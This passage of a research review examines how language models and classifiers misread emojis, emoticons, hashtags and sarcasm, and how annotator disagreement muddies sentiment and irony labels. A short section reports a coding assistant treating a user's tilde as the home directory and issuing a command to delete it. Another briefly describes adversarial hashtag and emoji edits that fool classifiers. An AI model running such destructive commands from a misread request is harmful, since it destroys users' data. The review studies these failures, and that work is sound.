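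The questions in EMODIS are about what an emoji refers to, and a model could mistake a literal bomb for a figurative one without misjudging anybody's tone. The category closest to tone is what Huang and colleagues call social intent, where the context might show whether a gesture is sincere or dismissive. GPT-4 got both answers right on 54.2% of these pairs, Ernie Bot on 44.7%, Gemini 2.5 on 28.5% and DeepSeek-V3 on 27.6%, compared with 89.3% for people. This was the hardest category for all four models, and Gemini's score was less than half its score when the clue was the order of events. The large gap between models and people therefore probably extends to tone. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, so we can't tell from these scores how large the gap is for the models people use now.

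### Emoticons read as code

Emoticons can also mislead a model about things other than sentiment. Unlike emojis, which have their own character codes, emoticons use the same punctuation as programming languages. In an example from *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding assistant running on GPT-4.1-mini to delete a temporary directory and ends the request with a friendly tilde (~). On Unix systems a tilde stands for the user's home directory, and the assistant issues a command to delete that entire directory.

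Six models then answered 3,757 coding requests that ended with an emoticon. On average, 38.6% of the answers did something other than what the user wanted, ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. More than 90% of these wrong answers were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them. The requests were designed to cause trouble, with emoticons chosen because they resemble code, so the rate in everyday use must be far lower.

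This is almost the opposite of relying too much on a smiley as a sign of happiness, because the model misses the friendly tone completely and treats the characters as part of the instruction. People who use a language model to label posts are unlikely to see this error, since the model only has to choose a label. But it shows that a finding about emojis may not apply to emoticons.

### Editing hashtags

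The available experiments that edit hashtags measure stance, and they test fine-tuned classifiers from before the current generation of language models. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Dogan, Altun and colleagues (2022) studied how people could hide their political views from automatic profiling. They tested BERT, first trained on ordinary text, and Twitter-RoBERTa, first trained on 58 million tweets, on the tweets collected by Mohammad and colleagues. Both models had then been fine-tuned to label a tweet as for a target, against it or neither.

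Three of the researchers edited the tweets by hand. They removed hashtags that seemed unnecessary to the meaning, added neutral ones such as #monday, or put a hash sign in front of unimportant words already in the tweet.

| Edit | Trials | BERT: right to wrong | BERT: wrong to right | Twitter-RoBERTa: right to wrong | Twitter-RoBERTa: wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hashtags | 57 | 19% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
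| Add neutral hashtags | 75 | 9% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn words into hashtags | 90 | 10% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

For BERT, removing hashtags changed whether the label was correct in about a quarter of the trials. The label itself changed at least that often, since it can also change from one wrong answer to another. The 57 trials used only 19 tweets, each edited by three people, and for each editor the result depended on only four or five tweets. The sample also included tweets that the researchers had chosen because BERT labelled them correctly, which left more room for its labels to get worse than to get better.

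Removal is also the edit most likely to change the meaning. The people who made the edits decided for themselves which hashtags were dispensable, and Dogan and colleagues warn that careless removal can alter what a tweet says. The other two edits carry less of this risk. #monday has no bearing on a tweet's stance on abortion, so where BERT's label changed in the second row, it very probably mislabelled one of the two versions.

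Imran and colleagues suspected that a hashtag in mid-sentence interferes with a model by breaking up the sentence, but they compared different disaster tweets, so they couldn't isolate the hashtag's effect. In their third edit, Dogan and colleagues kept the words and added only the hash signs, and some labels changed. The effect was modest. Each of the three edits affected Twitter-RoBERTa less than BERT, which had far fewer hashtags in its training data. Current language models have also been trained on a great many hashtags, so there is reason to hope that they would do at least as well as Twitter-RoBERTa, but this needs testing.

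Dogan and colleagues automatically applied seven kinds of edit to all 1,249 tweets in the test set, and removing hashtags appeared to be the least effective. Many of the tweets may have had no hashtags left to remove, because Mohammad and colleagues had already deleted the hashtags they had used to find the tweets.

Another experiment shows why leaving a cue in the training data can be a problem. *A Semi-Supervised Approach to Detecting Stance in Tweets* (2017) reports retraining simple classifiers after removing all hashtags from both the training and the test tweets. On the topic of abortion, a classifier that used word pairs and grammatical relations had done worse than one that used only single words, but it did better once the hashtags were removed. This is probably because a strong hashtag is enough to identify the stance, so a classifier that can use it gains little from the rest of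 the sentence.

Writers can exploit these effects deliberately. Dogan and colleagues see this as self-defence for people whose governments might punish them for their opinions. *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) treats added emojis as a way to attack text classifiers. Anyone who uses automatic labels to moderate posts or measure opinion should expect some writers to choose emojis and hashtags to mislead the classifier.

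### Editing sentiment words

Sentiment words are harder to test in isolation than hashtags, because changing them usually changes the tone too. One solution is to reverse the tone and check whether the model's label changes with it. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* did this with informal messages, some of which mixed English with other languages. A language model rewrote positive messages as negative and negative ones as positive, mostly by changing sentiment words, phrases, tone and emojis. GPT-4 Turbo and another version of GPT-4 labelled the rewritten messages about as well as the originals or better, with F1 scores of up to 0.98. Smaller and open models did much worse on the rewritten messages than on the originals, partly because they gave incomplete answers.

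GPT-4's success is weak evidence for or against over-reliance on particular cues. The rewriting changed several cues at once, all to match the new tone, so a model that looked only at the sentiment words would have succeeded too. The weaker models' failures are also hard to attribute to sentiment words, since those words should have led them to the right answer.

Sentences whose hostile words don't match their overall tone are a better test, and the plain-text part of Das and colleagues' study includes two kinds. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 91.0% of English sentences in which a negation made a hateful statement harmless, but only 41.0% of those that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Accuracy on the negated sentences fell to 40.7% in Arabic and 33.6% in Hindi. These tests don't change one word at a time, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the errors are what over-reliance on hostile words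 would produce.

### UNMASK

The experiments so far tested cues that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the choice as well. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a small rule that a computer can run, such as "the text contains the word *never*".
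2. A program applies every rule to the training data and keeps those that are clearly associated with a label. The association must appear in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program looks at texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, and keeps the rule only if the classifier chooses that wrong label more often there than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.

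For each accepted pair, the researchers compute how the edit changed the probability that the classifier gives to the suspect label:

change = probability for the edited text − probability for the original

If the average is clearly below zero, removing the pattern lowered the classifier's probability for that label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier exploits the pattern. The average is a finer measure than the flip rate because it captures a drop in probability from 90% to 70% even though the label stays the same.

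The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, two fine-tuned classifiers of the 2018–2019 generation. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the procedure confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither classifier depended on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though this pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten in the data. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

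In sentiment classification, Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing word patterns had no statistically significant effect on BERT's predictions. They trained the model on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and found ten word patterns in each that were closely associated with a label. They had enough texts to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. Removing these patterns lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. They had expected this result because they think sentiment words are what the task measures, which explains their correlation with the label and means they aren't shortcuts.

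An unchanged label after an edit is weaker evidence against the surface-cue explanation than it first appears, because the edit must remove the pattern but keep the review's sentiment. A fair edit of "a terrible, lifeless film" might be "an awful, lifeless film", and BERT should give both the same label. If it does, it doesn't depend on the particular word "terrible", but it may still depend entirely on the presence of some harsh word, and would then mislabel favourable reviews that contain one.

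The reviews are also labelled only positive or negative, so the experiment could not have shown the classifier misclassifying neutral text as either. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the sentiment test once, on one classifier, and a film review gives a classifier more information than most tweets do.

The procedure can detect reliance on words. On a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it found ten patterns, six of which involved words for demographic groups. Both classifiers relied on all ten when the edits removed any patterns that occurred together. The measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit, because removing a word nearly always changes something else. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label, so the checking is good but imperfect.

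### Measuring the weight of a word

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each word contributed to a model's answer. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Others trace the model's internal calculations, which requires access that companies don't normally give to their commercial models.

A high attribution score shows that the model used a word, but a sentiment word should get a high score in most posts, as "happy" should in the happy commuter's tweet about the new tram line. The score is evidence of over-reliance only when compared with how much weight the word should have had, as judged by readers or measured with a fair edit.

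A low score can be equally misleading. Suppose that a model gives the tram complaint a 90% probability of being positive, with these invented results for deletions:

| Version | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | |
| Without "Love it" | 84% | 6 points |
| Without the smiley | 85% | 5 points |
| Without either | 25% | 65 points |

When a model misreads a post as positive, a smiley and a cheerful word may together account for nearly the whole mistake. Deleting one at a time can still suggest that neither matters much, because the remaining cue is enough to keep the label positive. The same thing can happen in a controlled edit, so a low flip rate for smileys doesn't rule out that the model relies on smileys and cheerful words in combination. Testing for this requires removing the cues in pairs as well.

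Researchers can ask a model which words determined its label. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) has a model name the three most important words in a customer review, then shows it a slightly altered review with a different label and lets it revise the list. Because the list is only the model's own account of what it did, the researchers also blank out words and ask for replacements that would reverse the sentiment. If replacing the listed words is enough to reverse it, those words were at least important to the review's sentiment. They would matter to a human reader too, so the test doesn't show whether the model relies on them too much. For example, "amazing" is a sensible choice in "the pizza was amazing" even if the model gives the word too much weight.

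## Sarcasm tests, where wording and tone part

In most posts a cheerful word goes with a cheerful tone, so a model that relies too heavily on the word still gives the right label. In a sarcastic post the word and the tone differ, and the same reliance can lead to the wrong label. Nothing in the words "Love it" marks them as insincere, but readers understand the tram complaint because they know what cancelled trams are like.

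A model that relies too heavily on cues can make two opposite mistakes. If it takes the cheerful words literally, it will miss the sarcasm. If it has learned to associate gushing words and tags like #blessed with sarcasm, it will recognise the tram complaint, but it may also mislabel a sincere post such as "So happy with the new tram line!! #blessed" as sarcastic.

The prompt probably affects which mistake is more common. A request to label a post's sentiment doesn't mention sarcasm, whereas the question "Is this post sarcastic?" suggests that it might be. A model can therefore do well at spotting sarcasm when asked about it and still label sarcastic posts positive in an ordinary sentiment study. (Researchers often use "irony" and "sarcasm" interchangeably. The tweets they test most often, from a 2018 competition called SemEval, have labels for irony.)

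### Praise taken literally

The clearest measurements of missed sarcasm come from posts about research, which was also the subject of the tweets that Yang and colleagues labelled. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 invented posts of about 80 words each. The models classified each post as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a description of a standard procedure. The posts contained no hashtags or emojis, so only the wording could mislead the models.

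In one post, the writer claims to be deeply impressed by a classroom trial that raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm. The other 48 chose sincere praise, the label the wording suggests.

Half of the posts were spread evenly over the five categories. On average, the models recognised 93.8% of the sincere praise and 52.3% of the sarcastic criticism. The difference of 41.5 points is a conflict gap, but human readers' own gap should be subtracted from it, and Haman did not test human readers. The models also varied widely, with a quarter recognising at most 14% of the sarcastic posts and another quarter at least 92.5%.

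The other 500 posts were all sarcastic, and Haman kept only those that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread:

| Model | Sarcastic posts recognised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the 18.6 million science tweets, missed about three quarters of these posts, even though the prompt described sarcastic criticism as positive language used to criticise. It would presumably take much sarcastic praise of research as sincere. But that can't explain the puzzle in Yang and colleagues' data, because the tweets they thought the model had mislabelled were neutral announcements.

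The best models did not succeed by calling everything sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a macro F1 of 0.992 on the evenly spread posts, which is possible only with very few false alarms. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these posts, and Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, then checked the labels himself. This makes the posts easier than real ones in one respect, because the procedure probably removed those that would divide readers or that depend on knowing the writer. Some of the perfect scores may also be partly due to similarities between the tested models and the models that wrote the posts, though GPT-5 Nano's results show that belonging to the same family does not guarantee such a score.

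### Sincere posts called sarcastic

On real tweets, older models often made the opposite mistake. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* reports separate results for ironic and non-ironic tweets from the SemEval collection. Gemini 1.5 Flash called nearly everything ironic, so it correctly labelled 99% of the ironic tweets but only 6% of the others. GPT-4o-mini was more balanced, at 80% and 67%.

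Claude 3.5 behaved much like Gemini in a test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Commander-GPT*. Asked to reason step by step, it had an accuracy of 46.8% and an F1 score of 59.8% for the ironic class. The two figures together reveal what kind of errors it made. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + errors)

where hits are ironic tweets labelled ironic. With errors at 53.2% of all tweets, hits must be 39.6%. Since the accuracy is 46.8%, only 7.2% of all tweets were correctly labelled as not ironic. About 60% of the test tweets are not ironic, so Claude 3.5 raised a false alarm on nearly nine in ten of them.

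A similar calculation works for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images. *Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that it recognised 96.5% of sarcastic examples, but that only 59.4% of the examples it called sarcastic were labelled as such. Given its accuracy of 71.0%, it must have called about 47% of the non-sarcastic examples sarcastic.

These results show that language models do not simply take cheerful words at face value. They do not show why the false alarms occurred. A model might treat a hashtag or an exclamation mark as proof of irony, or it might just tend to answer "yes" when asked about irony. Sorting the posts that produced false alarms by the cues they contain would help to distinguish these explanations.

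### What the researchers saw in the errors

Three research teams offer explanations based on errors they inspected. Each team had built a system that splits sarcasm detection among several agents, which are model calls that examine different aspects of a post.

*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on GPT-4o. For each new post, the system finds six similar posts with known labels, three sarcastic and three not. Several agents then comment on the new post, and a final agent decides whether it is sarcastic. The paper reports "false positive rates" of 97.4% on SemEval tweets and 67.3% on IAC-V1, a set of posts from online debates.

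A false-positive rate is normally the share of *non-sarcastic posts* that a system calls sarcastic. That can't be the meaning here. A system with a rate of 97.4% would recognise only 2.6% of the non-sarcastic tweets. Even with perfect precision, its F1 for that class would be

2 × 1 × 0.026 ÷ (1 + 0.026) ≈ 0.051

and with a perfect F1 for the sarcastic class, its macro F1 would still be at most 0.525. The reported macro F1 is 0.871. The 97.4% must therefore be a share of the system's *errors*, which also fits the chart in which it appears, a breakdown of errors into false alarms and misses. The debate figure comes from the same chart and must mean the same thing.

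The number of errors follows from the system's accuracy on each dataset:

| Dataset | Labelled posts to draw on | Test posts | Errors, approx. | False alarms among errors | Misses among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD, television dialogue | 552 | 138 | 42 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| IAC-V1, debate posts | 1,595 | 320 | 81 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| SemEval, tweets | 3,634 | 784 | 107 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
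| IAC-V2, debate posts | 5,216 | 1,042 | 207 | 41.5% | 58.5% |

On SemEval, roughly 105 of the 107 errors were false positives. The test had about 470 non-ironic tweets, so the false-positive rate was around 22%. This is still a strong bias towards sarcasm, but far weaker than one might infer from the 97.4% figure, and much weaker than that of Claude 3.5 or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Zhou and colleagues blame the SemEval false alarms on hashtags and mentions of other accounts, which they think look like signs of sarcasm. They trace only one error in detail, and it concerns mentions. The tweet joked about people who refer to themselves in the plural. Because of the mention, the system's search for similar posts returned sarcastic tweets about accounts and followers, which misled the agents. One agent then detected mild irony, another detected mockery, and the final agent put the probability of sarcasm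 at 85%. GPT-4o might have labelled the tweet correctly without the retrieved examples.

One could test whether hashtags caused the 105 false alarms by comparing how common they are in those tweets and in the roughly 365 non-ironic tweets that the system labelled correctly. If hashtags are equally common in both groups, they are unlikely to be the cause. A better test would be to remove the hashtags from the false alarms and run the system again.

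The explanation for the debate posts is weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system relies on superficial rhetorical markers in IAC-V1 because it has too few labelled examples to draw on, and that the larger IAC-V2 makes it cautious. But the share of false alarms does not fall steadily as the number of labelled examples grows. It is highest for SemEval, which has more than twice as many as IAC-V1, and lowest for MUStARD, which has the fewest. Zhou and colleagues attribute the misses on MUStARD to the lack of sound and pictures, which is plausible for television dialogue.

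Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SEVADE*, likewise report that most of their system's errors were false alarms, but give no counts. Their one example is a debate post whose writer asks "Do you mean someone who was wrong?" and challenges an opponent to show that Newton had found evidence of God. One agent flagged a mocking rhetorical question, and another responded that such language is normal in a debate. The system labelled the post "sarcastic", but the reference label is "not sarcastic". Many readers would agree with the system. The agents were also responding to the tone of a question, not to a misleading hashtag, emoticon or cheerful word, since the post contains none.

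Zhang and colleagues describe both kinds of mistake in their *Commander-GPT* case study, which used tweets with images. Two of the prompting methods they compared missed the sarcasm in "the pa welcome center is hopping today", presumably because they took "hopping" literally. Another method had trouble with a tweet ending in a smiley, according to the discussion. Zhang and colleagues also say that *generated knowledge prompting*, in which the model writes down relevant background facts before answering, tends to treat hashtags as markers of sarcasm.

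Their evidence for the hashtag claim is confusing. They say a different method mislabelled a New Year greeting tagged #nihilistmemes by giving the hashtag too much weight. But the tweet's reference label is "sarcastic", so a method that took the hashtag as proof of sarcasm would have labelled it correctly. Two further examples in the discussion, including one about #womensmarch, do not appear in the tables of examples. The case study also has no counts, so it shows at most that such errors occur.

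### Datasets that give the answer away

Many researchers have labelled sarcasm by distant supervision, using a hashtag as the label instead of an emoticon. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey, describes the usual procedure, which is to collect tweets tagged #sarcasm, #sarcastic or #not and count them as sarcastic. The tag is useful because it comes from the writer, who knows what was meant. But searching by tag also collects some irrelevant tweets, such as "#sarcasm is popular among teens", which researchers have to filter out.

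Dataset builders then delete the #sarcasm tag. Some writers add it because readers might not notice the sarcasm otherwise, so the remaining text may not contain enough for people or models to detect it. If a model misses the sarcasm in such a tweet, that is weak evidence that it relies too much on cheerful words.

Researchers often label tweets without a sarcasm hashtag as sincere, but most people who are being sarcastic don't add one. When a model correctly identifies untagged sarcasm, its answer then counts as a false alarm.

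MMSD, a widely used collection of 24,635 English tweets with images, labels tweets as sarcastic if they have certain hashtags and as not sarcastic if they lack them. It also leaves out tweets containing words such as "sarcasm" or "irony", as *MMoE* (2023) explains. For *MMSD2.0* (2023), Qin, Huang and colleagues had people check all 14,075 tweets labelled "not sarcastic" and counted about 1,090 that were sarcastic, or nearly 8%.

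Deleting the #sarcasm tag also left other clues in place. Qin and colleagues found that the sarcastic tweets still averaged more than one hashtag, while the others averaged less than one. They also report that 80.7% of the distinct emojis appeared in only one of the two classes. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because an emoji that appears only once in the collection can only be in one class.

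MMSD2.0, the corrected version of the dataset, removes all hashtags and emojis and corrects the labels. RoBERTa, which uses only the text, had scored an F1 of 92.5% on the original tweets, higher than every system that also used the images. On the corrected version it scored 76.2%. Some of this drop may come from the new labels, and some from the loss of hashtags that carried real meaning. But a text-only classifier should not have beaten systems that also used the images, because the sarcasm in these posts often depends on the picture. In one example, the writer claims to love the traffic and the picture shows a jam.

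These clues also distort comparisons between fine-tuned classifiers and language models. A fine-tuned classifier can learn a dataset's peculiarities from its training examples, while a zero-shot model has no opportunity to do so. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both versions with a step-by-step prompt:

| | Original MMSD | MMSD2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, text only, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 76.2% | 16.3 points |
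| GPT-4o, text and image, zero-shot | 74.2% | 68.9% | 5.3 points |

On the original data, RoBERTa seems to be 18 points better at detecting sarcasm. More than half of that lead disappears on the corrected version.

Comparing the two versions also roughly tests the claim that generated knowledge prompting treats hashtags as markers of sarcasm. If it does, removing the hashtags should reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, and are given as ranges because those figures do not quite agree with one another.

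| Model | Sarcasm recognised, original | False alarms, original | Sarcasm recognised, MMSD2.0 | False alarms, MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 19–20% | 75% | 23–26% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 65% | 45–49% | 19% | 12% |

GPT-4o raised slightly more false alarms without the hashtags and emojis. The corrected labels should also have reduced its false alarms, so GPT-4o's results don't support the claim. The results for DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, fit the claim much better, since it called far fewer tweets sarcastic without the hashtags and emojis. Qin and colleagues removed both, so DeepSeek-VL may have been reacting to the emojis instead of the hashtags.

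Newer datasets are collected in ways meant to avoid these clues. *MMSD3.0* (2025) takes tweets without selecting them by hashtag, adds Amazon reviews, and keeps the emojis because they convey feeling. Deleting every cue makes a dataset harder to exploit, but it prevents researchers from testing whether a model uses the cues properly.

### Emojis in sarcastic tweets

Emojis can make a sarcasm test almost worthless as a measure of understanding. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, a study from October 2026, examined a set of some 16,600 English tweets, each with at least one emoji, of which 38% had the label "sarcastic". It trained three classifiers to recognise them:

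| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Combination of text, emoji and position features | 0.985 |
| BERTweet with a simple linear classifier | 0.974 |
| RoBERTa with a simple linear classifier | 0.991 |

RoBERTa, a 2019 model whose internal workings the researchers had not adapted to the task, made only about 150 mistakes in the whole collection. The researchers conclude that particular emojis are so closely tied to one label in this dataset that any reasonable classifier will score near the maximum.

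The dataset is clearly too easy, but the study doesn't establish that emojis are the reason. The researchers report deleting the emojis before all later language processing. If they also did this to the text they gave RoBERTa, the best of the three classifiers, its score must have come from the words. They also removed the hash sign from hashtags but kept the word, so any #sarcasm tag left in the data would have become the ordinary word "sarcasm". Training one classifier on the words alone and another on the emojis alone would show where the clues are.

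The position of the emoji is another clue. The association between the label and whether the first emoji came at the start, middle or end of the tweet was 0.49, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Sarcastic writers may place emojis differently, but such a strong link could also arise if the sarcastic and sincere tweets came from different sources.

People often describe sarcasm as a clash between a post's words and its emoji. The study's most useful result for the surface-cue explanation is how often the two clash in polarity. To measure this, the researchers scored the words with VADER, a program based mainly on a list of sentiment words, and took the emoji's score from the ratings by Kralj Novak and colleagues.

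| | Tweets | Words and emoji agree | Words and emoji clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 10,131 | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| Sarcastic | 5,267 | 55.3% | 44.7% |

A clash is therefore only slightly more common in sarcastic tweets. Before looking for one, the chance that a tweet in this table is sarcastic is 34.2%. Among tweets with a clash it is

(0.447 × 5,267) ÷ (0.447 × 5,267 + 0.392 × 10,131) ≈ 37.2%

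A model that labeled every clash sarcastic would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them and miss more than half of the sarcastic tweets.

The tram complaint shows why, because its cheerful words and smiley agree with each other but clash with the cancelled tram. Detecting that clash requires knowing how people feel about cancelled trams, which neither a list of sentiment words nor an emoji's average rating can supply. But a sincere writer may well soften bad news with a smiley, creating a clash without sarcasm.

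The real difference between sarcastic and sincere tweets could be larger than 5.5 points. VADER misreads some texts, and when a neutral text is forced into "positive" or "negative", whether it agrees with the emoji is largely chance. Both errors bring the agreement rates in the table's two rows closer together. Agreement of only 60.8% in sincere tweets suggests that such errors are common.

A single rating per emoji adds to the noise, and the study's main argument is that such ratings lose too much. For each of 62 emojis, it measured how similar the surrounding texts were to one another. The collision and fire emojis appeared in tweets on fairly similar subjects, while the angry face appeared in tweets about almost anything. Emojis with a narrower range of subjects tended to evoke more kinds of emotion in ratings by Spanish speakers, with a rank correlation of 0.51 over 47 emojis. The study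 also reports a correlation of 0.36 with how divided people were about an emoji's sentiment. (That second result is doubtful. The study describes the measure as the variance of the emoji's negative, neutral and positive shares. This is zero when the shares are equal and highest when all the ratings fall into one class, so a high value would indicate agreement.)

### How recent models score

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues tested language models on a wide range of social science tasks and found that the models generally did not beat fine-tuned classifiers at labelling. One task was to identify which of four kinds of figurative language, including sarcasm, a text contained. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, repeated this task in September 2026 with 19 current models. They used the same texts and the original prompts,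 adding one line that asked for the model's confidence.

| Model | Macro F1, figurative language |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 in 2023 | 17.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, lowest of the 19 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.0 |
| A Gemini 3.8 model, highest of the 19 | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa in 2023 | 99.2 |

The improvement is large, but the starting score of 17.5 is oddly low. Random guessing would have scored higher, so some of GPT-4's answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not match to a label. Ibrahim and Zaki note that such answers count as wrong. RoBERTa's 99.2 is also somewhat suspect, since a classifier that old is more likely to have learned patterns specific to the dataset than to understand figurative language better than Claude Opus 5.

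The task also doesn't test whether a model can tell sarcasm from sincere praise, the distinction that matters most here. The model only has to tell sarcasm from metaphors, similes and idioms. It could do well by learning to treat exaggerated cheerfulness as sarcasm, but it would then mistake happy posts for sarcastic ones.

On the SemEval tweets, models do have to choose between ironic and non-ironic. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the most recent general model with a score on these tweets. Liu and colleagues tested it zero-shot, and it reached 72.6% accuracy, against 64.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 scored between 70% and 75% on MUStARD and the two sets of debate posts. The multi-agent systems SEVADE and RAM-SD scored higher on the tweets, at 84.4% and 86.3%, but they had labelled training examples.

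Small differences between these scores mean little. *SEVADE* and *RAM-SD*, which share several authors, list accuracies of 74.0% and 65.9% for the same GPT-4o prompting method on the same tweets. Both also report some macro F1 scores above the accuracy, including GPT-5's on IAC-V1, which is impossible with two classes. The labels also limit the scores, because outside annotators and the writers do not always agree about what was ironic.

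Spoken sarcasm remains difficult for open models that can process sound and video. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested several of them on MUStARD++, a set of television clips. The best zero-shot model, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, reached a macro F1 of 63.1%, while a support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, reached 70.1% after training on the task. Television dialogue depends on voices, faces and earlier scenes, so this result is weak evidence of how models read short posts.

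The two most informative tests on short posts gave different results. The best inexpensive models of 2025 recognised nearly all the sarcasm in Haman's invented posts, while GPT-5 mislabelled more than a quarter of the SemEval tweets. The invented posts contain everything a reader needs, in about 80 words, and three strong models had already agreed on their labels. The tweets average 14 words and come without the surrounding conversation. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore come from missing context and disputed labels, which a better reading of the cues would not fix.

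## When human readers disagree about the same post

Some mistakes blamed on surface cues may instead come from ambiguous posts or doubtful labels, because a reference label usually records only the reading most annotators chose.

### One emoji, several readings

People often disagree about the emojis themselves. In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"* (Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2016), 304 people in the United States rated popular face and person emojis from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). Two people who rated the same picture disagreed 25% of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative. They disagreed most about Microsoft's drawing of a smiling face with tightly closed eyes, which 54% rated positive and 44% negative.

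Phone makers also draw the same emoji differently. The paper's title combines participants' descriptions of Google's and Apple's versions of one grinning face. A language model that labels text receives only the emoji's character code, which doesn't indicate which version the writer saw.

Typed emoticons seem to cause less trouble. Miller and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Walther and D'Addario, in which 226 students, mostly men, largely agreed about the sentiment of :-) , :-( and ;-) . But people who agree that a smiley looks happy can still disagree about what it means in the tram complaint.

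*Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (Miller, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) found that people who saw emojis in tweets disagreed about their sentiment roughly as much as people who saw them alone. The study had 2,482 participants and used the ten emojis that had divided people most in the earlier study. However, it excluded tweets with hashtags, links or mentions of other users. It also asked about the sentiment of the emoji, not of the whole tweet, so readers could agree that the tram complaint is angry and still disagree about whether its smiley is positive.

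Interpretations also vary with the reader. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, asked 523 people in the UK and China which of six emotions each emoji showed, and found that age, gender and culture all affected the answers. *Adolescent Emoji Use in Text-Based Messaging* cites research finding that younger Chinese adults sent a simple smile or another positive emoji to convey something negative more often than older ones did. How much a smile should count as a sign of positive tone therefore depends partly on who wrote the post, information a model usually lacks.

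### Readers' votes and writers' intentions

Readers also disagree about irony. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on 66% of the Twitter and Reddit posts in EPIC, a collection labelled for irony. This figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because each post had almost five annotators on average and a single dissenter is enough to count as disagreement. If each of five annotators independently departed from the usual answer on one post in five, they would disagree on about 67% of posts (1 − 0.8⁵).

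A majority vote hides disagreement among readers, and the majority label may also differ from what the writer meant. To measure how often this happens, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without sarcasm. One user's sarcastic tweet thanked an author for being entertaining at a book signing. The user explained that the author had accused them of lying about having a flight to catch, which nobody could have known from the tweet.

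Three outside readers then labelled each of the 459 tweets in the test set, and the researchers took the majority answer:

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Writer meant none | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were sincere. A program that labeled every tweet as its writer intended would get 76 of the 459 tweets (17%) wrong if researchers scored it against the readers' vote. Some of GPT-5's errors on the SemEval irony tweets may be of this kind.

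The readers also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair of readers. The table gives a kappa of about 0.51 between the majority vote and the writers' labels. The vote therefore matched the writers' intentions better than the low agreement between readers suggests, probably because combining three readers cancelled some of their individual mistakes.

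The writers' labels are also open to doubt. Oprea and Magdy kept 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets they received and all but one of the 3,708 sincere ones. A linguist had excluded sarcastic tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified, which presumably accounts for most of the removals. The 777 that remain are those an informed reader could accept as sarcastic.

A model can match readers' views of a post's tone well and the writer's view badly, or the reverse, so the right standard depends on the research question. A platform checking whether a post will offend people needs the readers' view, while a health agency studying what people think of vaccines needs the writers' view.

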